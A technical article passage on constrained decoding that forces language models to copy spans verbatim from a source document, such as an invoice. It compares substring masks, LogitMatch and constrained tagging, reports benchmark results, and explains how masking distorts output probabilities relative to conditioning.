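The software has to recompute the mask for each token. Testing a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens at each of the invoice's 127 positions would take about 16 million comparisons. The software can avoid most of them by storing the vocabulary as a trie, a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. After "Br", the remaining text is "no. Ship to Brno." at one position and "no." at the other. The software follows the branch for "n", then "o", then ".", and marks each complete token it passes as allowed. It stops when the tree has no branch for the next character, so it never checks tokens such as "not" or "north".

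LLGuidance walks its vocabulary trie in this way, skipping a whole subtree as soon as one byte doesn't fit. On a benchmark of difficult JSON schemas, it takes about 50 microseconds per mask on average. The CPU can compute the mask while the GPU computes the next scores, so the mask adds almost no delay as long as it is ready first. Masks for copying should be quick to compute because they allow few tokens. Only the select state requires checking every position, and its mask is the same for every field of a document, so the software can compute it once and store it.

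For long documents, a suffix automaton saves more work. It is a network of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a character. The paths from the starting state spell exactly the substrings of the document, so the arrows leaving the current state show which characters can come next. According to the documentation of dsa-templates, a library of data structures, the automaton has at most 2n − 1 states for a text of n characters, which is 253 for the invoice. A document of 10,000 characters has about 50 million spans but needs at most 19,999 states.

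The automaton stays small because substrings that end at the same positions share a state. In the invoice, "rn" occurs only inside "Brno", and "rn", "Brn" and " to Brn" all end at positions 111 and 125. The same text can follow each of them, so they need only one state. "Ship to Brn" ends only at 125, so it needs a different state.

The automaton's transitions are labeled with characters, but the model generates tokens. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) solves this by combining the automaton for the text with a second one that translates between tokens and characters. The second automaton depends only on the model's vocabulary, so developers can build it in advance and rebuild only the first for each new document.

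### From lists of names to whole collections

Earlier systems applied the same kind of mask to other sources. As Štulc and Drchal recount, GENRE, which De Cao and colleagues published in 2021, limited a model's output to entity names from a list stored in a trie. The list had to exist beforehand.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) moved the source into the prompt in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite, their question-answering system at DeepMind, wrote an answer, the title of a source document and a supporting quote, each between its own markers. The software had seven states: a start state, and two each for the answer, the title and the quote, one for being inside it and one for having just finished it. The model could use any token in the answer, but it had to reproduce the title of one of the supplied documents exactly. In the quote, a logit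 mask blocked every token that would depart from the documents' text.

The researchers introduced the mask because examples in the prompt weren't enough to make the quotes verbatim, especially long ones. A short round of fine-tuning helped, and the 280-billion-parameter model then quoted perfectly about 75 percent of the time without the mask. During later training, they penalised quotes that did not match the source even with the mask on, because their implementation was an unfinished prototype. The mask guarantees verbatim quotes only if it is implemented correctly.

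*Autoregressive Search Engines* (Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2022) extended the mask to a whole collection of documents. Its system, SEAL, has a model write short phrases that must occur somewhere in Wikipedia, then retrieves the passages that contain them. After "carbon", for example, the model might be limited to "tax", "dioxide" and "atom". A trie would have to store every suffix of every passage separately, so SEAL uses an FM-index, a compressed index that can search for phrases of any length.

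Their example is the string CABAC, with $ marking its end. The software forms all rotations of the string, sorts them alphabetically, and keeps only the first and last columns:

| Row | Sorted rotation | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $CABAC | $ | C |
| 2 | ABAC$C | A | C |
| 3 | AC$CAB | A | B |
| 4 | BAC$CA | B | A |
| 5 | C$CABA | C | A |
| 6 | CABAC$ | C | $ |

In each row, the last character is the one that comes just before the first in the original string. To find "BA", the software starts with its final letter, "A", which begins rows 2 and 3. Those rows end in "C" and "B", so "BA" occurs once. Sorting keeps repeated letters in the same order in the first and last columns, so the first "A" in one column is the same occurrence in the text as the first "A" in the other. This lets the software move from the last column to the first and continue with longer strings. Because the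 search runs backwards, a program that needs to know what comes next can index the text in reverse.

The time needed to list the allowed tokens depends on vocabulary size, not on the amount of text, as *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) also notes for its version of the method. The index also shows where a phrase occurs, which *1-PAGER* (2023) uses to narrow the search as it goes. Once the model has written "Ten Commandments", its next keyword must come from a document that contains that phrase. *RetroLLM* (2024) uses the same kind of index to generate evidence from a collection. Building the index for SEAL took about six hours on a single processor thread, which is reasonable for a fixed collection like Wikipedia. A short document such as an invoice can be scanned without an index.

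### Tokens, quotation marks and characters

The pseudocode assumes that a token is either part of the value or a closing quotation mark, and that the value is written the same way in JSON as in the document, but real output violates both assumptions.

The model may split text into different tokens in its output than the tokenizer did in the input. Semin and colleagues give the example of "Hello.", which might be tokenized as "Hello" and "." in the input but generated as "Hel", "lo" and ".". Spaces cause the same problem because many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. The invoice therefore contains the token " Brno", with a leading space, whereas the usual token after an opening quotation mark is "Brno". A mask that allowed only the input's tokens would block the usual first token of the shipping city, so it would no longer be complete. The pseudocode avoids this by comparing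 text instead of tokens and allowing any token that matches the beginning of the text that comes next.

Some tokens contain only part of a character. The euro sign takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding, and a token may hold only one or two of them. Software that compares bytes must therefore keep the field from closing in the middle of a character.

Quotation marks often share a token with other text. LLGuidance shows how one of Meta's tokenizers splits this line:

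```
{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}
```

The single token `":"` closes a field's name and opens its value, and `","` closes the value and opens the next name. A token can also combine a quotation mark with the start of a value, as in `"London`. If the mask takes effect only after such a token, "London" enters the output unchecked, which makes the decoding unsound. The software has to check the part after the opening quotation mark against the document. In the copy state, it should also accept tokens that start with a valid continuation and then close the field. Otherwise it forces the model to use less familiar tokens.

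JSON's escaping rules also cause errors, because a quotation mark inside a JSON string becomes `\"` and a line break becomes `\n`. If an invoice said Ship to "Depot 7", a mask that compared raw characters would treat the quotation mark before Depot as the end of the field. It would also block the backslash that JSON requires, since the invoice has no backslash. A postal address that runs over several lines has the same problem, because its line breaks also need backslashes.

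In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on copying passages exactly, including copying contract clauses into JSON strings. On that task, the models copied an average of 13.7 percent of the answers exactly without a constraint, and none with a rule-based mask that allowed only continuations of the source. The paper attributes this to the JSON strings without going into detail, and unescaped quotation marks and line breaks would explain it.

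A developer can escape the document first and build the constraint from the escaped text. Splitting that text into single characters is risky because a value could then end between the backslash and the quotation mark of `\"`. The backslash would escape the closing quotation mark, making it part of the value. XGrammar's constraint on chunks avoids this if each escape sequence is one chunk.

Two strings can also look alike but contain different characters. A document may have a non-breaking space where the model would write an ordinary one, or curly quotation marks where it would write straight ones. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent. The mask allows only the form in the document, and a model that gives the other form a much higher probability may continue with different text. Converting the document to a standard form before using it in both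 the prompt and the constraint prevents most such cases. The extracted values are then verbatim copies of the converted text, so the software has to store how positions in that text correspond to positions in the original.

### LogitMatch compared with tagging and indexing

Semin and colleagues tested how much the mask helps in practice by comparing LogitMatch with the three ways developers usually get a language model to mark spans. In tagging, the model copies the whole text and puts markers around the spans, without the mask that constrained tagging adds. In indexing, it writes start and end offsets. In matching, it writes the text of each span and software searches for that text in the source; LogitMatch adds the mask to this method.

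They used four tasks:

- finding people, organisations and places in 7,523 texts in 13 languages
- marking grammatical errors in 504 texts by learners of English
- marking errors in 867 machine translations into nine languages
- finding words in 1,000 random word sequences according to an artificial rule

The rule in the last task might be to find every word followed by "dry", unless "house" comes before it. The sequences contain many repetitions, so the task tests whether a method can tell identical strings apart.

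The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, the smallest of four open models, with its reasoning mode switched off. They are F1 percentages based on character overlap between the returned and correct spans, and a span must also have the right category. An occurrence number is an extra field in the model's output that specifies whether a span is the first, second or a later instance of a string.

| Method | Names | Grammar | Translation | Lookup |
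|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 73.3 | 27.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| Indexing | 19.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
| Indexing, with offsets inserted in the input | 33.7 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
| Matching | 74.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 42.8 |
| Matching with occurrence number | 73.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 70.1 |
| LogitMatch | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |
| LogitMatch with occurrence number | 72.4 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 68.6 |

Asking for raw character offsets worked worst on all four tasks, apart from one tie. The model has no direct access to the number of characters in each token, so its offsets are guesses. In one Czech translation, a different model, Gemma 4, gave offsets that started in the middle of one word and ended in the middle of another. Writing the offset before each word of the input helped some models a great deal. It raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B on names from 27.7 to 70.0, though matching still scored higher,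 at 81.7.

The mask did what it was designed to do on text with unusual spacing. One sentence in the names task mentioned the mayor of "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen left over from an older way of preparing text. Llama wrote "Saint-Gaudens", and the search for that string in the source failed. With LogitMatch it wrote "Saint - Gaudens", which the software could locate. (For a database of towns, the first version is actually the better value, so a system that has to copy would need to remove the spaces afterwards.)

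Whether the mask raised the overall score depended on the task. The next table compares matching and LogitMatch, both with occurrence numbers:

| Model | Names, no mask | Names, mask | Grammar, no mask | Grammar, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 72.4 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 78.3 | 75.2 | 18.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 81.6 | 79.1 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 88.2 | 89.8 | 38.6 | 45.1 |

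On grammatical errors, three of the four models gained about six points. The mask suits this task because models tend to correct mistakes as they copy, producing text that isn't in the source. Tagging was still better for every model, perhaps partly because a missing word has no text to copy, so with matching and LogitMatch the model had to name the preceding word instead.

The paper also describes an improvement on names, but its scores show a decline for three of the four models. Repeated runs typically differed by less than half a point, so the declines for Mistral and Llama are probably real. The paper doesn't explain them. One possible explanation is that without the mask, an invented name is discarded because it doesn't match the document, whereas with the mask, the model outputs a wrong span from the document instead.

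Occurrence numbers had by far the largest effect, but only on the lookup task, where they added roughly 30 to 50 points. Llama, for example, rose from 48.5 to 86.5 without the mask. The mask made little difference on this task because the models had little trouble copying ordinary English words. The numbers brought no clear benefit on names and translation errors, where few strings repeat. For the shipping city, the correct answer is "Brno" with the number 2. The software can reject a 3, but it can't determine whether 1 or 2 is right.

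Qwen3-8B did much better on most tasks with its reasoning mode on, and the mask helped less. On grammatical errors, the score for plain matching rose from 12.1 to 30.8 and the score for LogitMatch from 17.4 to 33.6, which roughly halved the gap between them. The mask applied only to the final answer, so the model could reason freely first. It sometimes listed the position of every character in its reasoning and reached the 16,384-token limit before answering.

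Matching requires shorter responses than tagging. By the paper's formulas, a typical text from the names task, with 112 characters and about two names, needs a response of roughly 165 characters for tagging and 85 for matching. The difference grows with the length of the document because a tagging model has to reproduce the whole text.

### Knowing when to stop

A mask can't determine where a value ends, which is often the harder part of copying long passages. On the benchmark in *When Copying Is Hard*, models typically either changed a token in the middle of a passage or continued past its end. A substring mask should prevent most of the token changes, but it still lets the model continue past the end. The rule-based mask left average exact-match accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.6 percent compared with 51.9 percent without it. It raised accuracy on code from 76.9 to 89.4 percent, but the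 failure on contracts offset this gain.

Its score on random keys was 54.5 percent both with and without the mask, which is odd because swapping a letter within a long key should produce text that is not in the source. This suggests that the baseline did not enforce the full substring constraint on that task, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well a carefully built mask would do.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues' own method, CopyGen, learns when to copy and when to stop. It finds the longest ending of the output so far that also occurs in the source, much as the set P does for a single field, and proposes a stretch of source text to follow it. The model then scores the proposed tokens one by one. For each, the software computes a margin:

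margin = score of the source token − highest score of any other token

A small trained layer raises or lowers each margin slightly, and the software keeps the proposed tokens before the first one whose adjusted margin is zero or less. In one case, the model would have written "Ipv" in the middle of a key that contained "IPv". The correct token's margin was just below zero, and the adjustment raised it above zero.

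CopyGen raised average accuracy to 70.3 percent, although it did worse than the rule-based mask on code, at 82.7 percent. It also doesn't guarantee that the output is copied from the source, because the model writes without restriction whenever too little of its recent output matches the source or a trained component switches copying off. Fine-tuning the models on the tasks without any copying method brought the average to 91.3 percent, and adding CopyGen raised it to 95.2. On contracts, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.7 to about 95 percent, so most of the original errors there came from selecting the wrong text or using the wrong format, not from an inability to copy.

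## Copying the whole document and marking spans in place

A substring mask keeps "Prague" out of the shipping city field, but it doesn't record which "Brno" the model copied. Constrained tagging does. The model copies the entire invoice instead of a single value, and puts a labelled marker around each span when it gets there. In the format that Štulc and Drchal use, the end of the invoice would come back as:

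```
Bill to Brno. Ship to <SPAN><LABEL>SHIPPING_CITY</LABEL>Brno</SPAN>.
```

Without the markup, this is exactly the original text. The model had copied 122 characters of the invoice when the span opened, so the span runs from 122 to 126 and can only be the second "Brno". If the invoice has no purchase order number, the model abstains by copying the text without using that label.

The format doesn't suit every schema. Spans can't overlap, so if an invoice said "Bill and ship to Brno", a single pass could not assign the city to both fields. The mask also lets the model use a label more than once. Lists of amounts require this, but if the model tags two strings as the invoice number, the software has to choose one.

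### Earlier systems that copy with markup

The idea predates the current method, but most earlier versions required fine-tuning. In *Structured Prediction as Translation between Augmented Natural Languages*, Paolini, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2021) trained a model to repeat a sentence with brackets around the names in it, partly to tell repeated names apart. The model had no mask, so it could miscopy. In their example, the output has "Aciclovir" where the input has "acyclovir", and the software recovers the position by aligning the two texts.

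GENRE, which limited its output to a list of entity names, also had a mode that used a mask to make the model copy the whole document and mark spans in place (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020, *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*). Outside a bracket, the model can copy the next token or open a bracket. Inside one, it can copy the next token or close the bracket. After closing it, the model must write the title of a Wikipedia article, as in "[Leonardo](Leonardo da Vinci)".

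*Cross-lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (García Ferrero, 2024) used a similar mask on models trained to tag names in English and then applied to African languages. Without the mask, the models tended to translate or split words while copying. For example, "Kaliforni" became "California", and "waseThekwini" became "wase" and "Thekwini". The mask allowed only whole words from the input and valid tags. It raised the average F1 of one model, mT0-XL, from 59.8 to 65.7, and its score on isiZulu from 39.2 to 66.7.

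*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) showed that ordinary models can follow a grammar written for each input. According to Štulc and Drchal, its grammars worked on whole words and needed workarounds for particular tokenizers. The LogitMatch researchers also tried to add a mask to tagging, but gave up because some tokens straddle the boundary between text and tag, as they report in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*.

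### The copy cursor and the four states

Štulc and Drchal's software keeps a cursor that marks how much of the document the model has copied. The cursor moves forward with each piece of copied text and stays in place while the model writes a tag. Copied text can continue only from this position, so the software, unlike a substring mask, doesn't have to track several possible sources.

What the model can write also depends on a state. It may be copying outside a span, writing an opening tag, copying inside a span or completing a closing tag. Here is how the last sentence of the invoice might go, starting after "Ship":

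| State | Cursor | Allowed | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| outside | 118 | beginnings of " to", an opening tag | " to" |
| outside | 121 | beginnings of " Brno", an opening tag | a space and the `<` of an opening tag |
| opening tag | 122 | the rest of the tag, with a label from the list | the tag for the shipping city |
| span | 122 | beginnings of "Brno" | "Brno" |
| span | 126 | ".", a closing tag | a closing tag |
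| outside | 126 | ".", an opening tag | "." |
| outside | 127 | the end of the output | the end of the output |

(The software counts bytes and converts them to characters afterwards. The table uses characters so that the numbers match the offsets given earlier.)

In the second row, the space and the `<` form one token, because tokenizers often attach a space to what follows it. The software allows this token, moves the cursor past the space and keeps the space as part of the copied text. In the third row, a label stays available only while it begins with what the model has written since the tag opened. If the schema also had a label for the shipping date, both shipping labels would be possible after "SHIPPING_", but only one after "SHIPPING_C".

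The model can end its output only when the cursor reaches the end of the document, so it can't skip a sentence or stop early. It can still tag the billing "Brno" as the shipping city, which is a selection error.

The software finds the tokens that continue the text by searching a trie of the vocabulary, as LLGuidance does. The search starts from a single position in the document and goes no deeper than the longest token in the vocabulary, so the time per step does not grow with the length of the document.

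The trie stores tokens as bytes, so a span can begin or end between any two characters, including inside a word. In one test set, which marks translation errors, 22 percent of the spans begin or end inside a word, typically at a wrong ending. A tokenizer may not split the word there, so a mask that copied the input token by token would miss some of these boundaries.

A copied token can end partway through an input token, but it can't extend into the next one. Štulc and Drchal also built a version without this limit. In tests with three smaller models, that version was less accurate at finding names in English news, and the gap grew with input length.

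### Characters, angle brackets and empty spans

Three further rules prevent errors that would produce plausible but wrong output. The first is that the software allows markup only between complete characters, because some characters take up several bytes. Without this rule, a span could start in the middle of the "€" in "€150" and leave two invalid fragments.

Angle brackets need a rule because the tags are ordinary text, so a `<` in the document looks like the start of a tag. If the invoice said "Discount: <5%", the software would treat the bracket as text to copy and would not let a tag open there. No span can therefore start at a literal `<`, which rules out two of the roughly 19,200 correct spans in the test data.

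The last rule is about empty spans. Normally a span must contain at least one character before it can close. Marking grammatical errors requires an exception, because a missing word has no text to enclose. In the sentence "I am student", the tag for the missing article would look like this:

```
I am <SPAN><LABEL>M</LABEL></SPAN>student
```

The developer specifies which labels may be empty and which must be empty. Two empty spans cannot close at the same position, because the model could otherwise keep adding them forever.

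### Reasoning first, copying afterwards

Štulc and Drchal use two-phase decoding so that the model can reason about the invoice before copying it. The model first writes its reasoning freely, and the mask takes effect at the marker that ends the reasoning. If the mask applied from the first token, the model would have to start copying immediately.

Some models can skip reasoning. Software that applies the constraint only after the end-of-reasoning marker would then leave the whole answer unconstrained. For these models, the first token must either open the reasoning or be a valid start of the copy.

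Štulc and Drchal tested four models at two levels of reasoning. More reasoning raised each model's average F1 by between 2.6 and 6.7 points, but the effect varied a lot. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gained 25.4 points on grammatical errors and lost 5.4 on names in several languages. More reasoning also took many more tokens. gpt-oss-20b wrote 1,290 tokens of reasoning per input at medium effort, compared with 207 at low effort.

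### How often the guarantee holds

The full evaluation covers six open-weight models, with about 5 to 117 billion parameters, and six datasets:

- names in English news
- names in 12 languages
- toxic passages in social media posts
- passages that answer legal questions
- errors in translations
- grammatical errors in essays by learners of English

With the mask, all but 56 of 255,312 outputs (0.022 percent) reproduced their input exactly. None of the failures was a copying error. In 28 of them, the mask was never applied, because the model used up its 18,000-token budget while reasoning or ended its turn before finishing. In the other 28, the budget ran out during the answer, leaving a correct but incomplete copy.

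The average failure rate is low, but long inputs fail more often. Štulc and Drchal simulated long documents by joining 64 sentences into one text. By my calculation from their figures, these texts account for only about 2,400 of the outputs but 46 of the 56 failures, so nearly 2 percent of them failed. Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning returned incomplete copies of 13.7 percent of the long texts in the multilingual names dataset. Under their scoring, a failed output contains no usable spans, so a system that processes long contracts would need a larger token budget or a way to split the text.

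The same prompts without the mask gave the wrong text in 34.6 percent of outputs. The smallest model, gemma-4-E2B, did worst on the legal passages. With reasoning off, it stopped after 32 tokens on average, and 99 percent of its outputs did not reproduce the passage.

Štulc and Drchal also compared their method with context-based prompting, in which the model returns a JSON list of spans, each with a label and a few surrounding words copied from the input. For the shipping city, it might return "Brno" with the context "Ship to Brno", and software would then search the invoice for that phrase. The search failed for 8.5 percent of spans on average, and for 22.4 percent on legal questions. Enforcing the JSON format with XGrammar didn't help. About 9 percent of spans still couldn't be found, and F1 scores changed by at most 1.8 points.

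### Why exact copies don't mean better extraction

Context-based prompting lost some of its spans but was still more accurate on four of the six datasets and about as accurate on the other two. The table shows average F1 for the three models tested with all three methods, each at two levels of reasoning. A span counts only if it has the right label.

| Task | Tagging with mask | Tagging without mask | Context-based prompting |
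|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English | 70.4 | 57.1 | 77.1 |
| Names, 12 languages | 66.5 | 62.7 | 84.0 |
| Toxic passages | 16.9 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Legal questions | 34.4 | 32.4 | 33.4 |
| Translation errors | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| Grammatical errors | 24.7 | 21.5 | 37.6 |

The smallest model pulls down the averages for constrained tagging. Without it, constrained tagging leads by almost 16 points on legal questions but still trails on the same four datasets. With medium reasoning, however, gpt-oss-20b did better with constrained tagging on four datasets, including both sets of names. The comparison excludes gemma-4-31B, the strongest tagger in the study, because the study didn't test it with context-based prompting.

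Most of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong spans. A model that copies the whole text passes every candidate span and has to decide each time whether to open a tag. Štulc and Drchal found that models open too many tags. On every dataset, the models missed fewer correct spans than with either other method, but many of the extra spans they marked were wrong. On legal questions, where half the passages contain no answer, they marked 1.13 spans per passage, about twice the correct number.

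Models also tend to close tags too late. The average span on legal questions was 138 characters long, compared with 63 for the correct answers. In English news, 12.8 percent of the tagged names had the right label but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7 percent with context-based prompting. Wrong boundaries would be a serious problem for an invoice number, but they matter less when a person reviews the suggestions, since it is easier to reject a wrong span than to notice a missing one.

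A rough comparison suggests that a simple repair step can provide much of the mask's benefit over unmasked tagging. Štulc and Drchal give an unconstrained output no credit if its text differs from the input, even by one space. Semin and colleagues tried to repair such outputs by estimating where each span should be and searching for the nearest match. With gemma-4-31B, repaired tagging scored 88.9 on multilingual names and 52.9 on grammatical errors, slightly above the 88.8 and 50.7 of constrained tagging. With Qwen3-8B, it was ahead by 3 and 11.5 points, though it was behind on translation errors. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, and repair can't provide certainty about a span's position.

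Fine-tuning may reduce selection errors. In *Seq2seq is All You Need for Coreference Resolution*, Zhang, Wiseman and Stratos (2023) trained models to mark which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Copying the full text with markers gave an F1 of 82.9, while writing only the marked spans gave 80.7. García Ferrero also got worse results when the model wrote only the spans. So copying everything seems to help models trained to do it, even though it hurt prompted models on most of Štulc and Drchal's datasets. Štulc and Drchal suggest light fine-tuning as a remedy but didn't test it.

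### When tagging costs less than a list

The mask barely affects generation speed. Models generated 19.5 tokens per second with it and 19.4 without it. The extra computation comes from copying text that contains no spans to mark. On legal questions, with long passages and few answers, constrained tagging needed 3.6 times as many tokens as context-based prompting when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the ratio fell to 1.3 because both methods used most of their tokens for reasoning. Copying also slowed the trained coreference model, which took about 40 minutes to reproduce the full text of a set of test documents, compared with 22 to output only the spans.

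Tagging becomes the shorter option when a text has many spans, but how many depends on what the list contains. Semin and colleagues estimate the length of each output in characters, for a text of n characters with m spans of average length l:

tagging = n + 28m

list of spans = 13 + m(29 + l)

The invoice has 127 characters. If each span is five characters long, the tagged invoice is shorter than a plain list of the spans only if there are at least 20 spans, more than any realistic schema would extract. But a plain list doesn't show which "Brno" is meant. If each entry also needs about 40 characters for a context phrase and its field name, tagging is shorter when there are three or more spans. This explains why constrained tagging was faster than context-based prompting on the learners' essays, which average 14 errors each.

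Some existing software methods could also speed up the copying by proposing a stretch of the source text and letting the model check several tokens at once, without changing its output. One of them, LLMA, raised the average speed from 59 to 282 tokens per second in the copying benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Štulc and Drchal didn't combine their mask with such a method, but it should work well for a tagged copy, since nearly all of the output is predictable.

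For many developers, the choice of method depends on their access to the model. If the interface returns only text, they can use context-based prompting but not constrained tagging or LogitMatch.

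## What a hard constraint does to the model's choices

A copying mask keeps out text that isn't in the document, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the strings it allows. The model writes a value one token at a time, and the mask blocks a token only when adding it would produce text that isn't in the source. By then the model may have written the start of a value that the document doesn't contain, and it can only finish with a different value that starts the same way.

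Suppose the copying mask applies to the invoice's total and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. The model has computed the correct total, 2040, and starts with "2". The mask allows "2" and then "0" because the invoice contains "2026", but it blocks "4" because "204" doesn't occur in the invoice. The model can now only end the field or continue with "26", so it outputs "20" or "2026". The mask has turned a correct inference into a selection error, and the wrong value passes any check that it occurs in the source.

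(The details depend on the tokenizer. If the model writes up to three digits as one token, the mask removes "204" at the start, and the model falls back on its next most likely beginning.)

### Masking compared with conditioning

There are two ways to exclude invalid values from a model's distribution, and they give different results. The first is the mask. Let p(t) be the probability that the model gives token t at some step, and let α be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows there. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α the feasible mass. The mask divides the probability of each allowed token by α so that they add up to 1 again, a step called renormalisation:

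q(t) = p(t) / α

For a complete value v, with the closing quotation mark as its last token, the divisions multiply:

q(v) = p(v) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

The second way is to condition on the whole output being valid. This keeps the model's probabilities for complete values, drops the invalid values, and rescales the others by a single number:

p(v | valid) = p(v) / Z, where Z = Σ p(w) over all valid values w.

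Conditioning preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to the valid values because Z is the same for all of them, but masking changes those relative probabilities because the product of the α's differs from value to value.

Some invented probabilities for the total illustrate the difference. Suppose the model starts with "2" 90 percent of the time and "1" 10 percent of the time. After "2", it gives 97 percent to "0" and 3 percent to "4", which leads to the travel price. After "20", it gives 99.8 percent to "4" and 0.1 percent each to "2" and the closing quotation mark. After "1", it gives 90 percent to "8", which leads to 1800, the price of the consulting alone, and 10 percent to "5", which leads to the hourly rate. The rest of each value is then certain.

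| Value | No mask (%) | Mask (%) | Conditioned on a valid span (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 87.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1800 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 240 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 69.7 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| 2026 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 2.3 |

With the mask, the model returns "20" or "2026" about 87 percent of the time, up from less than 0.2 percent without it. The mask shifts the probability of 2040 to these two values because they share its first two digits. In the formula, α is 1 for those digits and 0.002 for the next token, so dividing by α multiplies the probability of both values by 500. The mask removes nothing on the way to "240", so the probability of that value doesn't change.

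*AdapTrack* (2025) expresses the same effect as a change in the odds between two valid outputs:

q(v) / q(w) = p(v) / p(w) × (product of the α's for w) / (product of the α's for v)

Without the mask, "240" is about 31 times as likely as "2026". With it, "2026" is about 16 times as likely as "240".

Conditioning doesn't produce the right total either. It ranks "240" highest, which is the price of the travel, and a reviewer might find that error harder to spot than a year in an amount field. No method of choosing among the invoice's spans can return the correct total, 2040, because it doesn't appear in the invoice.

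Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that a hard constraint can't lower the probability of a correct answer it allows, because each α is at most 1 and the probability is divided by it. If the constraint excludes the correct answer, accuracy is zero. The proof assumes that the prompt, preceding reasoning and expected format are the same with and without the mask. It concerns outputs drawn at random, but software that always takes the most likely token can't lose an allowed answer either, because an allowed token that ranks first still ranks first after others are removed.

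Their experiments with eleven open models are consistent with this. In one, a second model extracted the answer from a first model's reasoning about a word puzzle. With identical prompts and reasoning, a mask that allowed only answers of the right form raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points for each of six models. They attribute most of the losses reported in earlier work to comparisons between different prompts or formats. A correct mask is therefore safe in this sense for a verbatim field like the invoice number, but it makes the right answer impossible for the total.

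### The trapped prefix

Between these two cases are fields where the document contains an acceptable value, but the model starts writing a different one. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the problem with binary strings. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string that ends in 1, and without a constraint it complied about 90 percent of the time. They then added a grammar that accepts any five-digit binary string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to about 30 percent.

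The model chose its first digit roughly evenly, since both digits can begin a valid string. Once it had written 0, the mask forced four more zeros. Even if all five-digit strings were equally likely, masking would give 00000 a probability of 1/2, whereas conditioning on the grammar would give it 1/17, because the grammar accepts 17 strings.

The invoice date sets the same trap. The model is used to writing dates in ISO order, so suppose it gives 96 percent to starting with "2", for "2026-03-03", and 4 percent to starting with "3", for "3 March 2026". The mask allows "2026" but not the hyphen, which the invoice doesn't contain. If the model had given only 0.1 percent to stopping after the year, the results are:

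- with the mask, "2026" at 96 percent and "3 March 2026" at 4 percent
- conditioned on a valid span, "3 March 2026" at 97.7 percent and "2026" at 2.3 percent

Conditioning would make this field usable, since a short program can convert "3 March 2026" to the ISO date afterwards. The mask moved all of the ISO date's probability to "2026" but, consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, didn't lower the probability of "3 March 2026".

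The mask doesn't account for how likely each first digit is to lead to a valid output. Park and colleagues use the term expected future grammaticality for the probability, c, that the model would complete a partial output validly if it continued without the mask. To sample from the conditioned distribution, the software would have to weight each next token t by p(t) × c, with c calculated for the text including t. A mask in effect sets c to 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however unlikely. For the date, c is 0.001 after "2" and 1 after "3", but the mask treats both as 1.

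### Making the valid answer likely before masking

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. If the field's description specifies the date as printed, the model will probably start with "3", and the mask will remove little probability. Reddy and colleagues note more generally that the feasible mass depends on the text in the model's context, so a developer can raise it without changing the model or the constraint.

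One method has the model write a free draft, then adds the draft to the prompt and generates the final output under the mask. This resembles the two-phase decoding used in constrained tagging. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the result directly into a JSON field. With the mask alone, it answered 27, an intermediate result, but with a draft it gave the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four reasoning benchmarks, drafting raised the average share of outputs that were both valid and correct from 32.9 to 43.5 percent.

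That gain doesn't come only from reducing the distortion, since a draft also gives the model room to work out the answer. Drafting requires an extra generation, and how much it helps with copying depends on what the draft contains. A draft that quotes "3 March 2026" helps with the date, but one that correctly concludes "the total is 2040" brings back the original problem, because it steers the model toward a number it can't copy from the source.

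### Searching among the valid spans

A more direct remedy is to score every candidate span with the model's original probabilities and choose the best. Grammars for program code accept far too many strings for this, but the invoice has only 160 spans of up to five tokens. Spans that start at the same place begin with the same tokens, so to score them all the model has to process only 34 short sequences, one from each starting point, which a GPU can do in parallel.

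For the date, "3 March 2026" scores 0.04 and "2026" scores 0.00096, so the first is selected. The amount of computation grows with the length of the document, and a contract of 10,000 words would require scoring about 10,000 stretches for every field. Identical strings get identical scores, so the scores can't determine which "Brno" is meant.

Beam search is an approximation that takes less computation. The software keeps the k most probable partial outputs instead of one and extends them all, which takes roughly k times the computation of keeping one. With k = 2, it would keep both the "2" and the "3" at the start of the date and find at the end that the "3" leads to the better span. This works only if the software ranks the candidates by the original probabilities. With the renormalised ones, "2026" would still win by 0.96 to 0.04. The search also fails if, at any step, k wrong beginnings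 are more probable than the right one.

Looking a fixed distance ahead is less reliable. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) describes estimating c by summing the probabilities of the tokens the grammar allows one step later. It notes that the error is small when most allowed tokens lead to outputs the model can finish. For the date, though, the constraint doesn't interfere while the model writes "2026", so looking one digit ahead after the first "2" reveals nothing.

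### Sampling from the conditioned distribution

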